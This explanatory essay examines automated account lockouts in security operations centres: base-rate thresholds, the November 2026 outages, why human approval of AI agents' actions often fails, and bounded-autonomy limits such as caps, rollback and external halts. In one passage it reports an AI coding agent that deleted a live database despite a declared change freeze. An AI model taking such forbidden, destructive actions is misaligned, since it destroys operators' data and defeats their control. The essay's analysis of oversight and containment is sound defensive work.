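| 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 0.5 | 91% |

Axelsson doubted that time would solve the problem, since faster computers produce more log data and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) still described the number of false positives as relatively high and argued that researchers should analyse them as closely as real detections.

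But Axelsson's argument doesn't clearly favour human review. He worried mainly that security officers would soon learn to ignore a detector with so many false alarms. He admitted that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, and relied on studies of places like power stations and paper mills. If he was right, asking a person to approve each action may fail for the same reason, though how often reviewers err is a separate question. Software keeps responding to alarms no matter how many have been false. This avoids the problem Axelsson described, but it also means the software will go on locking out ten innocent people for every thief for as long as the policy stands.

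### The threshold for acting at once

A detector that is wrong in ten of every eleven alerts may still be worth using to block people automatically if a wrongful block does little harm and a missed thief does a lot.

Let p be the probability that a flagged account is compromised. The SOC can either block the account at once or leave it open until someone reviews it. Let F be the cost of a wrongful block until review, and H the harm that waiting would allow if a thief really has the account. Blocking at once costs F if the account is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Waiting costs H if the account is compromised, so its expected cost is pH. Blocking at once is the cheaper choice when

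pH > (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + H).

For an ordinary staff account, illustrative costs might be F = $200 for a wrongful lockout and H = $20,000 for the harm a correct lockout prevents. The threshold is then 200/20,200, or about 1%, and the detector is well above it, with 9% of its flags correct. Blocking all 55 flagged accounts costs about 50 × $200 = $10,000 in wrongful lockouts and prevents about 5 × $20,000 = $100,000 in harm. The company saves a net $90,000 or so, even though most of the lockouts are wrongful.

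For a service account that a program uses to process all the company's payments, illustrative costs are F = $500,000 and H = $1,000,000. The threshold is 33%, so a 9% flag no longer justifies a block. Blocking has an expected cost of about $455,000, compared with $90,000 for waiting. A thief could do fifty times as much damage with this account as with the clerk's, but a wrongful block costs 2,500 times as much. The danger of losing an account to a thief therefore doesn't by itself justify letting software block it.

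The rule also sets a maximum false-positive rate for the detector. If thieves control one account in 10,000, automatically blocking ordinary accounts roughly breaks even at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the service account, blocking breaks even at about 0.02%, or one wrong flag per 5,000 legitimate accounts.

The calculation is weakest at H, the harm from waiting, because nobody can measure it directly. If H is $2,000 rather than $20,000, the threshold for ordinary accounts rises to 9.1%, and automatic blocking is no longer justified. Security teams have some reason to overestimate H because people blame them more for breaches than for lockouts. They may also underestimate F when the loss falls on someone else, such as a bank customer who can't pay the rent.

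A milder action can lower F a great deal. Suppose the software signs the user out and asks for a second proof of identity, which costs a legitimate user about $1 of time. If the thief can't pass the check, the threshold falls to 0.005%. With these illustrative numbers, challenging all 50,000 users without any detector would cost $50,000 and prevent $100,000 in harm.

### How review time changes the answer

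F and H both depend on how long the account waits for review. Suppose a wrongful block costs $50 an hour and a thief does $20,000 of damage in the first hour and little afterwards. If review comes after four hours, F is $200 and the threshold is 1%, as before. If the system blocks an account on Friday evening and nobody reviews it for 60 hours, F is $3,000 and the threshold rises to 13%, so the detector's 9% is no longer enough.

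The case for automatic blocking is weaker at a company with no weekend staff, even though such a company seems to need it most, because nobody is there to let wrongly blocked users back in. If few people work at weekends, F grows more slowly and the case recovers. If a reviewer answers within five minutes and the intruder needs half an hour to do anything serious, waiting for approval does almost no harm. Automatic blocking is most useful when review comes too late to stop an intruder but soon enough to release wrongly blocked users before the lockout does much harm.

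Waiting can also bring more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. In the example above, a flag from a second detector of the same quality would raise the probability of compromise from 9% to 99% if the two detectors make their errors independently.

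### When the errors arrive together

That condition often fails, and the threshold rule can then go badly wrong. For example, a feed of stolen passwords that has been right 95% of the time might suddenly flag 20,000 accounts. Software that applies the rule to each account will use the 95% figure and block them all, including critical service accounts.

But the burst is one event, caused by either a mass breach or a faulty feed. If a faulty feed is ten times as likely as a mass breach, and both would produce the same burst, the probability of a fault is 10/11, or 91%. Each flagged account's probability of being compromised falls from 95% to 9% because the feed flagged so many others with it. These figures are also illustrative, but the effect is general.

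At 9%, the software should leave the service accounts alone, since their threshold is 33%. It should also leave the ordinary accounts alone, though only by a narrow margin. Their original threshold of 1% would justify locking out all 20,000 users even though the feed is probably broken, but it applies only if someone releases a wrongly blocked user after four hours, at a cost of $200. By the recovery-queue calculation, 20,000 users restored at 200 an hour wait 50 hours on average. At $50 an hour, F rises to $2,500 and the threshold to 11%, slightly above 9%.

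H also changes, and may rise or fall. A thief with 20,000 passwords may only have time to use a few hundred before someone reacts, which lowers the average harm per account. But the thief may instead use them together to shut the company down, which would do far more harm than 20,000 separate thefts. The SOC therefore has to make one decision about the whole burst, comparing the total cost of a mass lockout with the total harm of a mass breach.

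The ten-to-one ratio is also a guess. If faults and breaches were equally likely, the burst would have a 50% chance of being a real breach, and blocking would look much better. The SOC can improve on the guess by looking for evidence that is much more common in breaches than in faults. Suppose that suspicious sign-ins follow within minutes in 90% of mass breaches but only 3% of feed faults. If the SOC finds such sign-ins, the odds change from ten to one in favour of a fault to three to one in favour of a breach. If it finds none, a fault is 99% likely. In April 2025, administrators looked and found no suspicious sign-ins on the flagged accounts.

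Software could make this check as well as a person could, as long as the check doesn't depend on the same feed. Ghanem gives a formula for why this matters. If b is the chance that one stage fails on a given case and t is the chance that a second stage fails to catch the error, then

P(both fail) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

If the stages fail independently, their joint failure rate is just the first term, the product of their average failure rates. The covariance raises that rate when the stages tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem writes about software flaws, but the formula also fits checks on accounts. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 50 accounts and a second check wrongly confirms 5% of legitimate accounts. If their errors are independent, the second check would wrongly confirm about two or three of the 50. If both use the same faulty data, it could confirm all 50, twenty times as many.

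Buying the second check from another vendor doesn't guarantee independence, because two vendors may license the same model or train on the same public data. Ghanem also cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' mistakes become more correlated as the models become more capable. An AI agent that reviews another agent's decision may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it looks. A simple search of the sign-in log could be a better check, because a bug in the password feed wouldn't affect it. Ghanem also hypothesizes that models which build, defend and test software will fail together in all three roles, but nobody has measured this directly.

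### The outages of November 2026

Security teams face a similar choice when they patch software. Installing a fix at once may break something, but testing it first gives attackers longer to use the flaw. This choice became a public dispute in November 2026, after a series of large outages.

Microsoft's email and other online services failed on 12 November, and the disruption reached 74 countries and lasted more than a day. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flight departures across the United States for more than four hours. Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures within days. There is no evidence that an autonomous security system caused any of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reported that Microsoft had ruled out AI agents as the cause of its outage, and that the FAA's administrator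 said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the agency's outage.

People dispute how far hurried security fixes were to blame for the outages, but nobody doubts that patching has sped up. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October update, up from about 170 a year earlier, as AI tools found flaws faster. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned of more instability because attackers now exploit flaws so quickly that companies must install patches instantly, according to Head Topics' *AI Accelerates Tech Outages Amid Rapid Patching Pressures*. In The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells autonomous attack-testing tools, said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours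 and without full testing.

The evidence is best for the NSA. Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the agency's network failure to maintenance related to PHP, a programming language used for websites. Researchers' AI systems had helped find serious flaws in PHP in October. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency then urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. Some website owners therefore chose to take their sites offline as a precaution.

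The evidence about the banks is thinner. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relayed a Washington Sun story in which three unnamed people said bank executives had privately blamed rushed fixes. Her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the story. According to NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* (2026), Chase's public statement mentioned only a software bug in an on-premise hardware system, which neither confirms nor rules out a patch as the cause.

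The largest outages fit the theory poorly. The FAA's outage began when a contractor installed a new router in Arkansas, and Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* (2026) reported that the router flooded the network with connection signals. Microsoft's defect did come from a fix, but the fix was hardly rushed. According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* (2026), the company began installing it on gateway servers in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft had tested it under load, though mainly on weaker machines than those where the defect was worst. The company also did not describe it as a security patch.

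The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, concluded that the outages had no single cause. It attributed the failures at the banks and the NSA to rapid patching, and others to routine faults. That seems about right, though the public evidence on the cause of the bank failures is weaker than Cato suggests. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) also describes the outages as separate failures, which did so much damage because many organisations depend on the same few systems.

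The base rate of attacks also matters when deciding whether to install a patch without testing it. The Straits Times cited a count by the security company VulnCheck in which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. If a company knew nothing else about a flaw, installing the patch untested would be worthwhile only if an attack would cost more than about 73 times the expected cost of skipping the tests. But companies usually know more than that. A flaw that attackers are already using is far more dangerous than the average one, while many others can wait for a few days of testing.

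Microsoft's outage, which involved no security decision, also shows how a safeguard built for separate failures can make a shared defect do more damage. When a server fails, Microsoft's traffic system automatically sends its users to healthy servers. This normally works well, but here the other servers had the same defect, and the extra load triggered it. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding. Servers that came back failed again immediately under the waiting traffic, so engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restore the earlier code and restart them before letting users back in.

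## What human approval adds and when it fails

Requiring a person to approve each containment action delays correct actions as well as mistaken ones. The delay is worth accepting if reviewers stop a good share of wrongful lockouts, but experiments suggest that reviewers often miss them, and that how often they do depends heavily on how the organisation sets up the review.

### What a reviewer can contribute

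A reviewer may have information about the business that the detector lacks. When the payroll clerk's account signs in from São Paulo, a company analyst might know that it is payday, or that half the finance team is in Brazil that week. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive jobs such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. One complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of the particular organisation.

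The interviewees blamed their own SOCs' lack of readiness more than the models, so part of this human advantage may be temporary. A company could give its software the travel calendar and a list of the accounts that run payroll. Some reviewers never had the advantage, since an analyst at an outside firm with fifty clients may not know which of them pays its staff today. Other human strengths may last longer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, lists contextual judgement and the ability to recognise attacks unlike any in the software's training data. It concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support leaving security-critical decisions entirely to AI.

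A reviewer who judges the case independently of the detector can also catch wrongful lockouts, as any independent second check would. But the reviewer will also reject some correct lockout requests, leaving a thief in the account. Ghanem expects people and models to make different mistakes because they learn from different material. He cites experiments in which manipulated inputs that reliably fool classifiers affected people only under severe time limits, and much less strongly. But he says whether a human reviewer is independent is an empirical question, and that independence disappears if the reviewer just reads the detector's risk score and agrees with it.

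Finally, approval creates a pause in which somebody may notice a mass error. In the Entra incident, any administrator who saw a third of the accounts at one company flagged within an hour would have suspected the alerts. Twenty reviewers who each saw one request at a time, each labelled as a leaked password, would have found the error much harder to spot and might have approved every request. The screen therefore has to show the total number of block requests, for example that there have been 400 this hour when there are normally two. A simple counter can raise that alarm without a reviewer.

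### An approval queue with 48 seconds per request

A reviewer who receives 600 requests in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each if she never takes a break. Fully investigating all 600 at twenty minutes each would take 200 hours, or 25 reviewers working the whole shift.

If she settles for a five-minute check, she gets through only 96 requests and leaves 504. Requests arrive at 75 an hour and she finishes 12, so after one hour 63 are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait more than five hours. In CrowdStrike's latest figures, the average intruder moves on to another computer after 29 minutes. She therefore has to choose between checking properly while real intruders carry on and approving requests without enough time to think about them.

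She also gets the average 48 seconds for each request only if requests arrive evenly. If 300 come in one hour, she has 12 seconds for each, and during such a burst somebody needs to stop and check whether the detector has broken.

People under this kind of load tend to approve requests with less and less thought, which security staff call approval fatigue. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites interview studies in which analysts described large volumes of alerts, erratic alert quality and missing context, which wore them down and impaired their decisions. More staff would help spread the volume, but even reviewers with plenty of time can make mistakes because of the information the software gives them.

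### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who worked with automated systems. They found that people become complacent, meaning they stop monitoring the automation properly, when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An analyst who approves lockouts between other investigations is in that position. According to Ghanem, their review also found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do little to prevent it. If so, telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much.

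Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to overlook problems the machine didn't flag and to act on its wrong advice. The report also finds that the bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a better-designed review might reduce it.

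*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think for themselves when an AI gives them suggestions. The researchers analysed results from 199 members of the public, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They made a simulated AI pick the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants had no AI, and others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Those given a cognitive forcing function had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

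| Participants who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation, were about six times less likely to find the right answer than people who never saw it. Cognitive forcing recovered part of this loss without reducing overall accuracy, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the suggestion. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, and adding a person lowered accuracy in both designs.

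Ghanem cites this experiment to support making reviewers judge before they see the machine's verdict. That is plausible, but the 27% is an average over all three forcing designs, and only one of them required a judgement first. The participants were also amateurs choosing food, not security staff dealing with an account theft in progress.

### Security analysts and a fallible agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best evidence on security analysts. Bono, a Microsoft researcher, tested Microsoft's own agent, which reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious and judges whether they are malicious. Each of 167 outside security analysts received a queue of 25 such emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, and 56 saw its verdict with a short explanation. The other 59 got the emails with the ones the agent considered malicious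 first, but didn't know an agent was involved.

The agent made no errors on the sample of 93 emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, a malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and a harmless one that it had supposedly called malicious. The table compares the control group with the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, no agent | Wrong answers, verdict shown |
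|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless, and correct | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, but wrong | 17% | 46% |
| Malicious, and correct | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 48% | 54% |

Seeing the agent's verdicts helped analysts a good deal with emails it had correctly cleared, but led them to miss far more of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. They had reason to trust the verdicts, since Bono had told them that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and in these queues 19 out of 20 were. On average, showing the verdicts on those 20 emails prevented about four false alarms and caused about 0.3 missed attacks. Showing them was therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about fourteen false alarms, and one that leads to a stolen account can easily do more.

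The last row is the one that matters for lockouts, since it shows how often analysts went along with a wrongful accusation. The difference between 48% and 54% was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The trial is too small to establish that. Each analyst saw only one planted error of this kind, and the results would also be compatible with an increase of about 25 percentage points. But suppose Bono is right and the verdict had no effect. Analysts still called about half of these harmless emails malicious, so an approval step with the same record would let through about half of the wrongful containment actions. (The trial paid analysts four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, which may have encouraged them to suspect too much. Real SOCs have a similar incentive.)

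These analysts also spent about two minutes on each email, while the reviewer with 600 requests has 48 seconds for each. Bono's table gives the analysts' times in seconds, but the figures only add up if they are minutes. There is little reason to expect better results from the reviewer, who has less time.

To address the missed attacks, Bono proposes that people stop checking the emails the agent has cleared, which the product already closes without review. Bono argues that this checking wastes analysts' time if they mostly agree with the agent anyway. The other option is to keep the check but hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has answered. No group in the trial did this, but the control group's results suggest that it would create many disagreements for someone to resolve. Without the agent's help, analysts suspected about a third of the harmless emails, so they would have disagreed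 with the agent on seven or eight of the 20 emails it cleared, although it was wrong about only one.

Hiding the recommendation can also make people trust good advice too little. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that this happens particularly with experienced analysts. Its tool shows evidence for and against each type of attack but does not recommend a classification, so analysts have no answer to copy. It is still unclear how well such designs work in a real SOC, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes studies of their effect on analysts' decisions as scant.

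Field evidence is harder to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who spent over a year inside a SOC and built an AI companion for its analysts. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused the companion's output in the report that closed the ticket. The reuse figure alone can't show whether the output was very good or analysts had stopped questioning it. Analysts also became more comfortable trusting the companion as they shaped its behaviour, which would be expected in either case. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees worried about this sort of over-reliance. They had learned to fear false alarms in conventional SOC work, but grew more concerned about missed attacks as they delegated more to language models.

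### Skills that fade

A reviewer needs enough skill to do the job without the machine. Bainbridge pointed out in the 1980s that people get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, because they have to take over less often. The cases that still need them also tend to be the hard ones.

The standard example, recounted in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but when the aircraft stalled, a junior pilot kept raising it. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where they mainly monitored the systems.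 Investigators found several causes, including poor feedback from the controls, so lack of practice is only part of the explanation.

A SOC could slowly get into the same position. If an agent handles all the ordinary alerts, the senior analysts get out of practice and the new ones never learn what an ordinary alert looks like. Nobody would notice until the agent failed and the analysts had to judge 600 requests without it.

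### Ghanem's conditions for effective review

Ghanem sets out seven conditions that a human review must meet, each with something an organisation can measure. He adds that an operator who can't meet them shouldn't count as oversight.

| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises it regularly | Catch rate on planted errors when working without the machine |
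| The reviewer has enough time | Median review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
| The evidence, its source, the machine's uncertainty and the limits on its authority are all on hand | Missing fields in the decision records |
| The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record, and how often the two disagree |
| The reviewer stays alert | Catch rate on planted errors over time, and override rate against the machine's known error rate |
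| The reviewer does not belong to the team that builds or runs the model | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Somebody can stop the system in time | Time taken to stop it in drills |

The override rate is the share of requests that the reviewer turns down. Suppose the software is known to be wrong in 5% of its requests, so that about 30 requests are wrong in a shift of 600. A reviewer who catches only one error in ten would still turn down three on average, and the chance that she turns down none is about 5%. If she goes a whole shift without an override, she is very probably missing more than nine-tenths of the errors. If she goes ten shifts, she is very probably missing more than 99%. She may be reading every request carefully, but her approval isn't stopping any of them. Ghanem's remark that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above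 zero "is not reviewing", even if the official procedure says she is, rests on this arithmetic.

An override rate that matches the machine's error rate doesn't show that reviewers are checking requests properly. A reviewer who turned down every twentieth request without reading it would have an override rate of 5%, the same as the machine's error rate, but would catch only one or two of the 30 errors. Management could easily produce this behaviour by setting a target for overrides. Planted errors are a better test because the organisation knows the right answer to each one. A planted request must look like a real one, and the system must not carry it out if the reviewer approves it, or the test will lock out a real person. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20 planted errors, or 80%, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

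When the reviewer doesn't have enough time, Ghanem would let the system act without approval within preset limits and have people check a sample afterwards. He hypothesises that at high volume this catches more errors than requiring approval for every action, though nobody has tested it. Our reviewer can properly check 96 of the 600 requests in a shift, or 16%. If she spots 90% of the errors in that sample, she finds about four of the 30. Reviewing all 600 in a hurry would catch more if she spotted more than about 14% of the errors, and Bono's analysts caught 46% with two minutes each. If the errors are unrelated, her attention would have to deteriorate very badly before sampling caught more.

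But the result is different when errors share a cause. If one broken rule produced all 30, she only needs to find one to identify the rest, and her sample will almost certainly contain one that she spots. She can then investigate the cause instead of rushing to the next request, though the 30 users will already have lost access.

### Who takes the blame

If the reviewer approves a wrongful lockout in 48 seconds, the record will have her name on it. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, even if that person had little control over it.

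Her argument depends on how organisations divide control and responsibility. Flight 447's autopilot counted as working correctly under its certification as long as it gave the pilot the specified time to take over, whether or not a pilot could realistically recover in that time. Because the software had handed over as designed, only the pilots could be said to have failed. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying.

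Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the operators needed to know the water level, and the control room had no direct indicator of it. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter that set off the accident. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might be charged. A preliminary federal report later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's own safety features would probably have braked in time, but Uber's self-driving mode had switched them off.

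An approval button can shift blame to an analyst. The vendor can point out that its product asked for permission, and the employer can point out that it kept a human in the loop, so neither has to explain why one person had 600 requests to review.

Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, and it concerns public blame rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer instead of the technicians. Operators seem most exposed to blame in the days just after a well-publicised accident, but the public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. The operators in her other cases had also made real mistakes. An analyst who had ten minutes and clear evidence but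 approved without looking deserves some of the blame.

The main reply to Elish is that somebody has to answer for a lockout, and software can't. She agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, but objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's. Ghanem adds that people choose more carefully when they expect to have to justify their choices. This supports naming a person for each decision, but naming works best when that person has choices to make. The analyst can't hire a second reviewer, repair the detector or change what the screen shows first. If the analyst expects more blame for a breach than for a lockout, putting her name on each decision may just teach her to approve every lockout.

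Ghanem's accountable owner sets the policy, so it makes more sense for the owner, rather than the analyst, to answer for the outcome and explain why the analyst had only 48 seconds to decide. The record should still name the analyst, because she can explain what she saw and why she agreed.

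## Limits on what a system may do alone

A company can decide weeks in advance which lockouts need no reviewer, rather than leave each decision to someone under pressure with 48 seconds per request. Under this approach, called bounded autonomy, the accountable owner defines an action envelope, the set of actions the software may take alone at machine speed. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval. If such an action can't wait, Ghanem would not let the software take it at all.

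Unlike the reviewer, the owner can ask the payroll department which days matter, test the policy on last year's alerts and take a week to decide. But the owner judges a whole category of cases and never sees the payroll clerk's case. If half the finance team is in Brazil this week, the software will not factor that in unless someone has written it into the policy's conditions.

Something other than the restricted software also has to enforce the envelope. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. A snapshot saved the data, and the vendor then separated development data from production data, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. A language model can't use a permission it doesn't have, even if it fails to follow an instruction. If the software's credentials don't let it disable administrators,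 it can't lock one out by mistake.

### Five criteria and one rule

Ghanem rates each action on five criteria.

- **Consequence** is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important because it "converts an error into a cost".
- **Time-criticality** is high when the decision can't wait as long as a competent reviewer would need.
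- **Verifiability** is whether something independent of the acting model can check the decision. Fixed tests and formal proofs score highest. A second AI model only counts if someone has measured how often the two fail together.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can shape the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the defence itself, for instance its detection thresholds.

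A rule then turns the ratings into the highest level of autonomy the action may have.

| Maximum level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | Reversibility and verifiability are high, and consequence and exposure are low |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Time-criticality is high, and so is reversibility or verifiability; or the action misses only one L4 condition |
| L2, approval of each action | Consequence is high or reversibility is low, and there is time for an informed review |
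| L1, advice only | Verifiability is low, and consequence or exposure is high |
| Always a human decision | Changing an envelope, disabling a control, retraining or replacing a model, accepting the remaining risk |

The accountable owner decides what counts as "high" and must record that decision. Two companies can therefore follow the same rule but give their software quite different powers, which Ghanem admits is a weakness for anyone comparing the companies.

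### The rule applied to four actions

Ghanem rates actions like the first two below himself. The ratings for the other two come from applying his rule to a typical company.

| Action | Consequence | Reversibility | Time-criticality | Verifiability | Exposure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a duplicate alert | Low | High | Low | High | Low | L4 |
| Block a network address, with automatic expiry | Fairly low | High | High | Medium | High | L3 |
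| Disable one ordinary employee's account | Medium | High, if rollback works | High | Low | High | L3 |
| Revoke every credential in the organisation | Very high | Low | Varies | Low | High | L1 |

The duplicate alert qualifies for L4 only if the software can recognise duplicates reliably. Two alerts from the same rule about the same file on the same computer are easy to match exactly. If the software instead uses a language model to compare alerts for similarity, verifiability is low, and an intruder may be able to make a new attack resemble an old false alarm. Under a strict reading of the rule, the action then drops to L1.

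Blocking an IP address is usually a minor action, but the address may belong to an office or a mobile network, so one block can shut out hundreds of people. Ghanem asks that blocks expire automatically and be rate-limited.

Disabling the clerk's account meets the conditions for two levels. It is urgent and reversible, which allows L3, but it is also hard to verify and open to manipulation, which points to L1. Ghanem doesn't say which should prevail. His examples suggest L3, since he allows it for address blocks even though attackers shape the traffic. He also allows it for isolating a production computer if there is a tested way to restore it automatically. Otherwise, isolating the computer needs approval at L2, and it makes sense to treat the clerk's account the same way.

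After a mass sign-out, people can sign straight back in. Revoking every credential is far more drastic because it cancels the passwords, keys and certificates that people and programs use, and staff have to issue new ones. At 200 users an hour, reissuing credentials to 20,000 users would take 100 hours, and the programs would still need new keys. Neither reversibility nor verifiability is high, so the rule does not allow L3. If independent evidence made the theft easy to verify, the rule would allow L2, where the software prepares the whole operation and a person approves it. The company can decide in advance who gives that approval overnight.

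### Caps and protected accounts

An hourly cap stops a broken signal from locking everyone out immediately, but it doesn't limit how many people are locked out at the same time. If false alerts keep triggering lockouts at the cap of 20 an hour and staff restore each account after four hours, 80 people are locked out at any moment. Over a 60-hour weekend without staff, the number reaches 1,200. A second cap, on the total number of accounts disabled at the same time, would stop the software at, say, 50.

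*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes both kinds of cap for AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. Before each action, the system also estimates which services and customers the action would harm if it went wrong, and whether other work in progress would make the harm worse. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action and calls a person. SOCs need something similar, because five security tools, each capped at twenty lockouts an hour, can together lock out a hundred people an hour.

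A list of accounts that the software may not lock keeps it from shutting out the people who could stop it. The list should include the emergency access accounts and the accounts of programs that the business can't run without. It should stay short, and an alarm on any listed account should go straight to a person, with a deadline for answering.

### Expiry and rollback

Automatic expiry ends lockouts that everyone has forgotten. In the earlier example of an unstaffed weekend, expiry after eight hours would cut the cost of a wrongful lockout from $3,000 to $400. The threshold for blocking would fall from 13% to about 2%, which the 9% detector would meet.

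Automatic expiry only works if it doesn't let a real thief back in. A block on an IP address can usually lapse, because attackers change addresses anyway. But a thief can still use a stolen password after an eight-hour lockout, so when the lockout ends, the account holder should have to go through a recovery procedure with a second factor and a new password.

Rollback needs a record of the earlier state. Malik's system saves a device's configuration before changing it, checks the result afterwards and restores the old configuration if the device gets worse. Restoring an account takes more than re-enabling it, since the containment action may also have cancelled sessions, removed group memberships and spread to other services. The only way to find out whether rollback works is to lock a test account and time how long a full restoration takes.

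One automated system can also undo another's actions. Microsoft warns customers about routines that regularly check that every active employee's account is enabled, because they could re-enable an account that the defence had just disabled during an attack.

### Staged rollout and a second indicator

A new rule may contain a mistake, so after a report-only trial the company should apply it to a small group before extending it to everyone. This catches errors that show up during normal operation, but not a sudden fault in the signal like the one in Entra.

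Requiring a second indicator from an independent source protects against a false signal. In the clerk's case, the second indicator might be a new mail-forwarding rule, in addition to the sign-in from São Paulo. This requirement slows the response somewhat and misses thieves who leave only one trace. It also offers little protection against an attacker who wants to cause lockouts, because actually attacking many accounts can produce several accurate indicators.

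### A halt that needs no normal sign-in

If the other limits fail, somebody has to stop the system. The stop button is often in a web console that staff sign in to through the identity provider, so nobody can press it if the system has disabled the administrators' accounts or the identity provider is down.

Ghanem wants the halt mechanism to be outside the system it stops, because an attacker who has corrupted the models has compromised every check that depends on them. The mechanism could be a local account on the server that runs the automation, with its password kept in a safe, or a way to cut that server's connection. A simple watchdog program could also trigger the halt, say after 50 lockouts in ten minutes, as long as a named person is responsible for the threshold.

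The halt control is also a target for intruders, because using it switches off the defence. Its use should therefore raise an alarm that doesn't depend on the same console. Users who are already locked out still have to wait for rollback after a halt.

### Milder actions

A less disruptive action makes the other limits less necessary. At the earlier figure of a dollar per user, wrongly asking 20,000 people for a second login factor costs about $20,000, whereas locking them all out could deprive them of a million hours of access. The second factor won't stop every thief, because some phishing sites pass the victim's code to the real service as the victim types it. It also doesn't work for programs, which have no phone to check.

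Another option is to restrict an account instead of suspending it. In Microsoft's Defender security suite, the "contain user" action blocks a suspicious account's access on protected computers but leaves it enabled at the identity provider, while "disable user" suspends the account itself. Containment disrupts less normal work, but an intruder may still be able to use services that don't depend on those computers.

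Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026), in *Self-Healing by design*, write about naval and aviation systems, where an overreaction can be as damaging as an attack. They suggest that a ship may need to keep an important radar running even though someone has probably compromised it. Their demonstration program regularly restarts its components to clear out intruders. They propose showing the operator a countdown before the main component restarts, with a button to postpone the restart, though not indefinitely.

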